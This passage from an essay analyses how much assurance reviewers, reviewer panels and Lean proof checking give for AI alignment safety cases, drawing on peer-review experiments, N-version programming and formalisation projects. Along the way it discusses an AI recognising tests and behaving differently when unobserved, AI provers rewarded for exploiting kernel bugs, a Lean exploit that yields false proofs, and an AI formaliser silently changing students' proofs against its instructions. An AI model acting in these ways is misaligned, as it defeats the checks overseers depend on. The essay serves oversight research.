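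Omissions are especially hard to catch. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many measures and published only the ones that worked. A company could likewise run ten sets of honesty tests on its office assistant and describe only the best one. The safety case would contain no false sentence, and a reviewer would have to think to ask for the other nine.

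### What months and pay would change

Whether months of paid work would help an alignment reviewer much depends on why reviewers miss flaws. Mathematics doesn't fit a model in which every flaw has the same 29% chance of being found in each two hours of reading. Under that model, a reviewer would find 82% of flaws in ten hours and practically all of them in two weeks. If referees caught 82% of flaws in their ten hours and authors repaired them, at most 18% of published papers could be flawed, but Bergman found errors in a third.

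Suppose instead that reading can never expose 40% of flaws, and that each of the others has a 48% chance of being found in two hours. The detection rate after two hours is still 29%. It rises to 58% after ten hours but can never exceed 60%. If a fifth of arguments start out flawed, the residual flaw probability then cannot fall below about 9%. The 40% is invented, and mathematics and medicine differ too much for an exact comparison, but some such limit seems likely. When Litvak ran the same models on the same papers three times, the repeats found no additional errors.

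Extra effort should help most with flaws that reviewers miss because they skipped a step or stopped early. A reviewer paid for months of work could reconstruct every inference, as Katz did, and keep going after finding the first fatal flaw. Reviewers should also catch more errors if each has exact questions and a way to check the answers outside the text. Claude Opus 4.7 caught more mathematical errors when it had detailed instructions, and still more when it could run calculations. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of misquoted citations because its designers required it to fetch and read the cited papers, while no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already learned that literature.

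For the office assistant, the equivalent would be access to the training records, the full list of tests and the model itself. A reviewer could then notice that nine sets of tests were missing, or write new questions that look more like real work. Spending longer reading the safety case would not let a reviewer do either. It also would not settle a dispute about how much evidence is enough, or make reviewers doubt a premise that everyone in the field takes for granted.

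A paid reviewer who hopes for another contract also has a reason to judge an argument favorably, a risk that unpaid referees mostly avoid. Some mathematics editors let the author suggest a technical referee, even a colleague in the same department, because they regard correctness as an objective question. That is defensible for a proof, but an alignment argument contains many premises that call for judgment, which leaves more room for bias.

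A company could measure its reviewers the way the *BMJ* did, by planting serious flaws in draft safety cases and counting how many they catch. The test would need to be large. A panel that caught all of 20 planted flaws might still have a true detection rate as low as 86%. Reducing the probability of a serious flaw from a base rate of 20% to 1% after review requires a detection rate of 96%. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the panel would have to catch 74 out of 74. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about the kinds of flaw the company had thought to plant.

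## Whether more reviewers give more assurance

A company that can't make its reviewers better can hire more of them. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.7 probability of missing a serious flaw, roughly the rate in the medical experiments, and that reviewers miss flaws independently of each other. Two reviewers then both miss the flaw with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, five all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and ten all miss it with probability of about 0.03. Hiring more reviewers would then be an easy way to get high assurance, but it fails if reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

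### The blind-spot formula

Let c be the share of serious flaws in the shared blind spot, which no reviewer of a given kind would notice. Let q be the probability that one reviewer misses a flaw outside the blind spot, and k the number of reviewers who separately examine the argument. A flaw can get past all of them in two ways. With probability c it lies in the blind spot, and everyone misses it. With probability 1 − c it lies outside, and all k reviewers miss it with probability qᵏ. So

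probability that all k reviewers miss a flaw = c + (1 − c)qᵏ

Holding a single reviewer's miss rate at 0.7 isolates the effect of the blind spot. If 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone, then 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.7, where q is the chance that a reviewer misses a visible flaw, so q is about 0.57. Five reviewers together miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57⁵, or 34%, of flaws, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below 30%. The last two columns of the table assume that 20% of arguments start out flawed and that reviewers never reject a sound one.

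| Reviewers | Flaws all miss, no blind spot | Flaws all miss, 30% blind spot | Residual flaw probability, no blind spot | Residual flaw probability, 30% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 49% | 53% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 17% | 34% | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% | 0.7% | 7% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 0% | 7% |

With this blind spot, even an unlimited panel gives less assurance than four independent reviewers. After five approvals, 88% of the remaining flaws are in the blind spot, so a sixth reviewer would catch about 5% of all the remaining flaws, compared with 30% for the first reviewer.

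The 30% is invented, and a company would have trouble measuring the real figure. If it planted flaws and tested reviewers in pairs, it would need several hundred flaws to tell whether both reviewers miss 49% of them or 53%. A test with ten reviewers would need far fewer flaws, because the share that all ten miss would be 3% in one case and 30% in the other. But any such test covers only planted flaws. Litvak's AI reviewers all missed the same 7 of 100 planted errors, and the share of natural flaws that they would all miss could be much larger.

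The formula also draws too sharp a line between visible and invisible flaws. Suppose instead that a reviewer has a 95% chance of missing each flaw in one half and a 45% chance of missing each flaw in the other. The average miss rate is still 70%, and no flaw is invisible. But five reviewers working separately would all miss 40% of the flaws, and twenty would all miss 18%. Simple multiplication is too optimistic whenever some flaws are harder to find than others.

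All these figures hold only if one objection is enough to stop an argument. If five independent reviewers decide by majority, and those who see the flaw can't persuade the rest, the panel rejects a flawed argument only when at least three of them notice the problem. That happens 16% of the time, so the panel does worse than one reviewer alone. But letting any reviewer block approval also blocks sound arguments. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound arguments, ten independent reviewers will unanimously approve only 35% of them, and the company will be tempted to overrule lone objectors.

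### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have faced the same problem with *N-version programming*. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

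Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

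Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such tests, given each program's failure rate. On two tests, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected by chance.

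About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot to check for 180. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

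Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or testing may remove individual slips and leave the mistakes that many people make. The second would matter a great deal for expert review, because an alignment argument reaches outside reviewers after its authors and their colleagues have corrected the flaws they could see. The submitted version therefore probably has a higher share of flaws that many people miss than the first draft did.

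The experiment does not give a value for c. It used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating it. Reading also differs from programming, since people might notice a mistake in someone else's work that they would have made themselves. Even so, capable people working separately did not fail independently, so multiplying reviewers' miss rates needs some other justification. Testing is unlikely to provide one where the stakes are highest. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability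 that life-critical software needs.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the organisers split the whole programme committee in two for these papers. In 2021 they made a new split for each paper and did not tell the reviewers that a second copy existed. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues compare the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

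| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

So a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used records from another conference, ICLR, to simulate pairs of three-reviewer committees, and reproduced the 2021 figure. This suggests that ordinary differences between reviewers are enough to explain it.

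These figures mostly measure agreement on merit. When the organisers asked committee chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and the committees hadn't really disagreed. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. The conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had recommended them, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So a second group can catch errors that the first missed, but the experiment can't show how many errors both missed, and c depends on that number.

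The ethics flags come closer to testing whether reviewers detect problems. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Either each set missed most of the problems, or the reviewers didn't share a standard for what to flag. In the first case more reviewers would help, but in the second the panel would first have to agree on a standard.

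On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. The reviewers on a committee had read one another's comments and discussed the paper, so three matching votes may have been closer to one independent opinion than to three. A company that reports unanimous approval by five experts should also report what each expert thought before the discussion.

### Panels that checked real proofs

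In the formula, k is the number of people who examined a given step, which can be far smaller than the number who signed. If twelve experts divide a proof into twelve parts and each examines one, k is 1 for every step.

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger fraction of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. Their proof consists of a long text and, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), three major pieces of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the referees' difficulties delayed full publication until 2006.

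Twelve more referees with the same tools would also have been unable to check all the calculations. In January 2003 Hales instead announced the Flyspeck project to formalise the whole proof. The project finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. A computer can check the main formal statement in about five hours, apart from three large calculations that need separate checks. The referees had made this remedy possible by saying which part they could not check. If they had simply approved the paper, outsiders would have seen twelve signatures and assumed that somebody had verified the calculations.

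The missing part was harder to see in the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians divided the work of listing all these groups across hundreds of papers. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but for one family, the quasithin groups, there was only an unfinished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. The theorem survived, but for two decades people had relied on a proof that nobody could have checked in full, because part of it had not been written. A safety case could have the same defect if the testing, security and training teams each approved their own chapters and each assumed that another team had checked whether the tests covered the assistant's tools.

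In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. Liu recounts that nine mathematicians verified the disproof and wrote an explanation of it, and that Anthropic reported days later that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Writing the explanation was probably a better check than nine signatures, because people who have to explain a step can't skip it, as Nick Katz found with Wiles's proof. The second disproof is a different kind of evidence, because an error in the first would not affect it unless both used the same faulty idea.

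AI has made extra reviewers and extra versions of a program almost free. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again as a result. But Liu describes twelve rounds of AI checking, by three systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, that found no error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. A thirteenth check then found an error that affected three places. If each round had an independent 30% chance of catching it, all twelve would have missed it only 1.4% of the time. The successful checker, OSVerify, ran on an older OpenAI model than the one in the failed rounds, but it worked differently. One agent proposed possible errors and another tested each proposal. Liu helped to build OSVerify and chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often such a switch succeeds. But it does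 show that twelve approvals can give much less assurance than they would if the rounds were independent, even when they come from different companies' models.

The committee that examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof checked whether its formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones, which further reading of the proof would not have done. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof showed that a quantum version of it exists mathematically. OpenAI supplied a Lean version that a computer could check, and Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that a 1,147-page text would come out later. The committee's five members, chaired by the physicist David Gross, therefore concentrated on the definitions and statements, as *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum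 Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explained in early November.

The five panel members found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. If they had only checked whether OpenAI's stated theorem was proved, all five could have approved the submission without noticing the problem. However, they withheld the material while they worked, so no outsider could review it during those weeks. After much criticism, Douglas and colleagues released the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed. They still think a short delay is useful, because readers then get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. They also favour a fixed time limit, which would keep that benefit without shutting out other reviewers for long.

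### How to keep reviewers from missing the same flaws

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for causes that could disable every copy of a part at once and then change the designs, rather than relying on chance to make them fail differently. A company could do the same with reviewers by asking what they all assume and then finding a reviewer who doesn't share those assumptions.

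Suppose two panels each have a 30% blind spot. If the blind spots are identical, adding the second panel leaves the lowest possible residual flaw probability at 7%. If they are unrelated, both panels are blind to only 9% of flaws, and that probability falls to about 2%. For the office assistant, a statistician who reads test results and an engineer who examines the model's internal workings should share fewer blind spots than two statisticians. But people using different methods can start from the same mistake. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier software project in which one person wrote all the specifications, although they were in three different languages. If the statistician and the engineer both accept the company's definition of honesty, neither will discover that it doesn't count misleading silence as dishonest.

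Reviewers who work apart can't copy one another or defer to the most famous among them. But working apart doesn't prevent mistakes they would all make anyway, as the students in Virginia and California showed. It can also stop reviewers from combining their partial doubts. One may notice that the test questions are old, and another that the training data has no cut-off date, but they would suspect that the assistant had memorised the answers only if they shared what they had noticed. It therefore seems best to collect written verdicts first and let the reviewers talk afterwards.

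Paying reviewers to find flaws in the argument should make them try harder, which lowers q. In the example with a 30% blind spot, three hostile reviewers who each miss only 20% of the visible flaws would together miss 31% of all flaws, fewer than five ordinary reviewers would. The reward would not shrink the blind spot, and it could encourage petty objections, which raise the false-rejection rate. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that the argument is sound if the work would cost more than the prize, or if the company did not let the reviewers run the assistant.

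**Independent supporting lines.** The measures above all aim to catch flaws, whereas a second line of argument can protect the conclusion from a flaw that everyone has missed. Giddings and Mangano intended their layers of reasons about black holes to do this. Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, modelled a safety claim with two "legs", one from testing and one from formal verification. In a plausible example, the second leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third. If the legs had been independent and each alone had left a 10% chance of failure, the second would have cut the doubt to a tenth.

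They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when all its evidence is favourable. Suppose the office assistant passes its 1,000 honesty questions, then gets a perfect score on a set of questions so hard that the testers expected any system to fail some of them. The testers might suspect that it recognises tests, which would also weaken the first result.

The blind-spot formula also applies to lines of argument, with c as the chance that a shared premise is false. Two independent lines that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail 1% of the time. If half of that 10% comes from a premise they share, both will fail a little over 5% of the time. Tests and monitoring of the office assistant could easily share the premise that it behaves the same when it believes nobody is checking. Strict limits on which files and accounts it can reach do not depend on that premise, so they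 would probably add more to the case than another set of tests.

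## What proof assistants catch in accepted proofs and what they leave to experts

Human reviewers skip steps that look routine, and several of them often skip the same ones. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, so it removes that cause of missed flaws almost entirely. But it can't check whether the statement being proved is the right one.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants Lean to check that the sum of two even numbers is even. The work goes like this:

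1. The author writes a formal statement: for all whole numbers m and n, if there is an a with m = 2a and a b with n = 2b, then there is a c with m + n = 2c.
2. The author writes a formal proof, which takes c to be a + b and cites a library theorem for the fact that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).
3. Lean expands this proof into a complete record of its logical steps, including any that the author left to automatic tools.
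4. A small program, the *kernel*, compares each step with a fixed set of rules. It accepts the proof if every step fits and rejects it otherwise.

If the author had taken c to be a × b, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because 2a + 2b and 2ab are usually different. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how. An AI model can guess thousands of times without doing any harm, because the kernel rejects the bad guesses.

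Authors can leave gaps in a proof while they work by writing "sorry", a placeholder that closes any goal, true or false. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2. A finished proof must not contain "sorry".

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors. Hales also argues that Lean's underlying logic deserves trust, because it rejects as a syntax error any attempt to write the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, the idea in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1901. According to Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, earlier work showed that this logic is free of contradictions exactly if ordinary set theory remains so when one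 adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinities. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a problem for set theorists too. Mistakes in code and translation are a much more practical worry.

Until recently the main obstacle to formal proof was the labor it took. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had taken 11 days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more.

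### Errors that formalisation exposed

In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalising the theory of divided powers, which stand in for expressions like xⁿ/n! in number systems where division by n! is impossible. In arithmetic modulo 2, for example, x²/2 has no meaning because 2 equals 0. Crystalline cohomology, an important tool in number theory, depends on divided powers. The formal proof got stuck, and Chambert-Loir traced the problem to a lemma by Norbert Roby whose proof misquoted one of Roby's earlier results.

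Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told the story on his blog that December. The lemma seemed to be false, and without it Roby's construction no longer worked. Buzzard did not believe that crystalline cohomology was wrong, since mathematicians had used it successfully for decades, but he then had no complete proof of a result it needed. An appendix to a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus already contained a different proof of that result.

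The lemma went unchallenged for decades because nobody who used crystalline cohomology needed to reread Roby. A referee checks the paper and trusts its references, but Lean requires a proof of every result that a formal proof relies on, however old, unless the author explicitly assumes it.

A formal proof sometimes mostly confirms what its author hoped. Approval from Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, would have been good evidence for one of his own proofs, but he had "some small lingering doubts" about it and asked for help checking it. According to a presentation from the Lean project (2026), a team under Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it. The work took about 18 months.

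Besides the quasithin gap, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups had left out another case, which Harada and Solomon later repaired, according to Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*. In October 2026, Axiom Math's counterexamples refuted more than 30 published claims connected with the classification. Axiom Math also produced a formal proof of the classification itself, so the theorem can be proved without those claims, whatever part they played in the original papers.

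Nie and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University, used AI to formalise large parts of the same literature. In about seven months they produced more than 994,000 lines, including a new formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important early part of the classification. They sort the defects that can turn up in the sources into five kinds:

- typographical errors
- missing conditions
- ambiguous wording
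- incomplete arguments
- incorrect statements

Only an incorrect statement necessarily makes a result false, and a missing condition often has a harmless fix, as with most of the seven *Annals* theorems that were false as stated. But when a proof attempt fails, it can be hard to tell which kind of defect caused the failure, or whether the source has a defect at all. Nie and colleagues point out that the source or its translation may be wrong, or the AI may have overlooked an earlier result that the proof needs. A failed formalisation is therefore a reason to look for an error, but only a counterexample or a mathematician's diagnosis can establish that one exists.

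Before 2026, people mostly formalised famous theorems, whose proofs many people had already read. These theorems survived, usually with small repairs, but that doesn't tell us much about ordinary papers.

### 25,000 papers at once

Google DeepMind's Formal Papers project, which appeared in early December 2026, covers ordinary papers on a scale nobody had tried before. An AI model translated the definitions, theorems and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers into Lean. When it couldn't prove a claim, it sometimes looked for a counterexample. According to miho's Czech article *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, the project covers 25,031 papers, 90% of them from 2021 to 2026. The project flags a refuted key result in 1,109 papers (about 4%), and about 75% carry some remark, often about a difference in wording.

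Three flagged papers show how much the flags differ in seriousness. 新智元 describes one on Bayesian learning, whose proofs assume that a loss function reaches its minimum. The counterexample is a loss that keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. The AI added the missing condition and proved the corrected results, which may be only slightly weaker than the originals.

miho describes two that look worse. A paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* claims that certain averages approach 1, and the project reports a case in which their real part stays at one half. The disputed claim is also in the published version, which rules out the possibility that the AI merely read an old draft. The AI repaired that claim by another method but found further problems that it could not repair. The other paper, from the refereed conference ICALP, says that an extra rule makes a system of proofs more powerful.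 The project's objection is that the extra rule already follows from the old ones. It disputes three claims and offers no fix.

The 4% figure is not an error rate, because the collection includes preprints that no referee has approved, and a flag may come from a mistranslation, an overlooked condition or an outdated version of a paper. Google DeepMind warns on its *Formal Papers* site that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals, and whether the AI has correctly stated the major theorems that papers cite. 新智元 compares the risk to a pupil who miscopies a sum and then solves the wrong one correctly. The project's records list papers as reviewed by an AI agent and their authors as not yet contacted, so the number of flags that authors would accept is unknown.

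The true rate of false key results could be above or below 4%. If 40% of the flags were correct, the AI found a false key result in about 1.8% of the papers. It must also have missed some. George Bergman found incorrect results in 13% of the papers he reviewed, but he read every paper closely and counted more than the key results. DeepMind could narrow the range by sending 100 randomly chosen flags to the papers' authors, and by planting false theorems in other papers to see how many the system catches.

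### When the formal statement is the wrong one

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard proposed four questions for anyone who hears that a computer has checked a theorem. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

To show how the statement can go wrong, Buzzard writes what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

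Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon notice this mistake, because the kernel would reject every attempt. A mistake that makes the statement true but too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author excluded zero but accidentally required a and b to be equal. The equation would then be 2aⁿ = cⁿ, which has no solution because the nth root of 2 is not a fraction. The kernel would accept a short proof, and somebody who looked only at the theorem's name might think Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

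Anyone who knows Lean could spot that slip in a single line, but many statements are much longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The statement that Axiom proved about finite simple groups relies on more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional finite simple groups.

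He regards Axiom's proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right, which makes sense for many possible errors. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it. But a definition that mistakenly let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so people still have to check the definitions for that kind of error.

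Reviewers don't always catch mistakes in definitions. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) described how a correspondent, perhaps using AI, sent a correct counterexample to a minor lemma in one of his papers. Both the correspondent and the referee had missed an earlier and more important mistake, a wrong description of a definition on which all the later statements depended.

A paper can also come with correct Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that had Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of them contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

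AI translators make enough mistakes to need supervision. In a small test by Nie and colleagues, 6 of 10 translations were right before any review. Translation is difficult partly because a statement takes its meaning from the surrounding text and from conventions that the author never writes down (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*). Feng, Mao and colleagues built a test set of 460 items in which people had labelled nearly 5,000 individual phrases, so a checker must identify which phrase went wrong and under which reading. The system in *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) stops whenever a sentence has more than one reading and leaves the choice to the author, because only the author knows which one is right.

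The company that wrote an alignment argument can say what it meant, but it may prefer the reading that is easiest to prove. Someone outside the company should therefore write the formal statement, or at least approve it before the proof begins, much as the Yang–Mills committee wrote its own tests for OpenAI's theorem.

### Compiling, extra axioms and kernel bugs

Few people can check whether a proof of 13 million lines compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He would make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A company with a very large safety case might also have to lend its reviewers a machine.

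Code that compiles may still not prove the theorem from ordinary mathematics, because Lean lets an author add an *axiom*, a statement that the kernel accepts as true without proof. Someone could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. Comparator, a tool in the Lean package index, also guards against such tricks. The statement and the proof are in separate files, and the user lists the permitted axioms. A user who doesn't trust the author of the proof can therefore fix the statement to be proved in advance.

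*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an example from September 2026 in which Lean produced two different results for cutting one character out of a text at an extremely distant position. By Lean's logical definition the result was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company's researchers used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual marks of success.

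The proof had used an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. This option appears as an extra axiom in the list of axioms the proof depends on. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and completed the repair within five days. Until then, the success marks would have misled anyone who did not also list the axioms.

A real soundness bug had been found in the kernel that summer, which meant the kernel could accept a proof of something false. The developers fixed it, and Leo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem on 1 August. Such bugs matter more now that AI writes most of the proofs. A mathematician is unlikely to hit one by accident, and the result would probably look absurd. But training that rewards an AI model whenever the kernel accepts its proof also rewards it for exploiting any such bug it finds.

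DeMillo and Lipton count "regress" among the three fatal faults of automated proof, along with specification and utility. If people trust a proof because a program checked it, they need a reason to trust the program, and then a reason to trust whatever checked that. This is hard to answer logically, but in practice people can run the same proof through several kernels by different programmers. Lean 4.36.0 includes a command that does this, using Lean's own kernel in two ways and four separately written ones. One of those four has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. A false proof would have to get past all of these kernels, though they aren't fully independent. One is a translation of another, and Knight and Leveson found that programmers working separately often made the same mistakes.

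Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how an AI-written website used Buzzard's four questions to audit its own 26 Lean files. All six checks accepted every file, but two files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The site's AI agents listed another 20 possible mismatches for later. The audit was small and not independent, but nearly all the problems it found were in the sentences people would read, and none were in the logic.

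### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

A formal statement can be right while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. It is true that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a bad proof that wrongly factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on neither factor being negative, although x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could conclude that the original argument was sound.

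This happens because the AI writes a Lean proof using the human text as a guide, then revises it until the kernel accepts it. This process doesn't reward keeping the original reasoning, and if that reasoning is wrong, the AI has to abandon it to get a proof accepted.

*LeanSide* (2026) gives some idea of how often translating a written proof into formal language changes its meaning. Its developers built a system that checks students' proofs step by step with Lean, and experts judged whether it had treated each step faithfully. They judged that it had not for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, the system had silently corrected a small error because the formal version wouldn't compile otherwise, although its instructions told it to preserve the student's meaning. Unfaithful translation is therefore more common in incorrect steps, which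 matter most when the purpose is to find errors.

In OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, the paper and the Lean code differ in places. The proof shows that a smoothly flowing fluid under a suitable outside force can develop infinite speeds in finite time. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the size of one function using four extra derivatives of another. The Lean code uses five, so it proves a weaker result. A second estimate differs in both its formula and its method of proof.

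Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. The functions in Lemma 8.6 have derivatives of every order, so the weaker bound was enough to prove the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative version elsewhere is relying on a claim that Lean has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any other. That seems right for readers who want the methods, but those who care only about the main theorem can rely on the formal proof, provided that it states the theorem faithfully.

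They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They rank this problem as harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is already impossible in general. The result concerns worst-case texts, so it doesn't show that translation usually fails, but it does rule out a perfect automatic check that a translation is faithful. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the need for checking, because someone would then have to check the new translation.

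A company could easily end up with a safety case in which reviewers have approved the prose and a kernel has checked the formal appendix, but nobody has compared the two. The prose might then contain a mistake that the AI corrected in the appendix without reporting it, and engineers would build from the prose.

### What Lean could check in an alignment argument

Mathematics written in ordinary English can be translated into Lean if its terms have exact definitions. Applied Modeling Lib, a project that formalises papers in applied fields, includes alignment. It has finished 38 papers across all its fields, and people judge how well the Lean code matches each one. In the argument about the office assistant, only some parts are defined exactly enough to translate.

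| Claim | What Lean could check | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that lies on more than 0.3% of questions would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time | The whole calculation, if the questions are independent random draws | Whether they were |
| The assistant always defers to the off switch, as in Nayebi's theorem | That the inequality between the weights guarantees it | Whether the real assistant maximises such a sum, and whether a "working" switch means what an engineer would mean |
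| The assistant cannot open files outside its own folder | That the program granting access never approves such a request | Whether the formal description matches the real computer |
| The tests resemble deployment | Only that later steps use this premise correctly | Whether it is true |
| The assistant is honest | Whether this follows from the premises, given a formal definition of honesty | Whether the definition leaves out misleading silence |

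The claim about deployment shows the limit most clearly. In Lean, the company could let D stand for the source of the test questions and prove a theorem about the lie rate on D. The kernel would accept the proof even if the company named D "deployment", because nothing in the proof depends on what real users ask.

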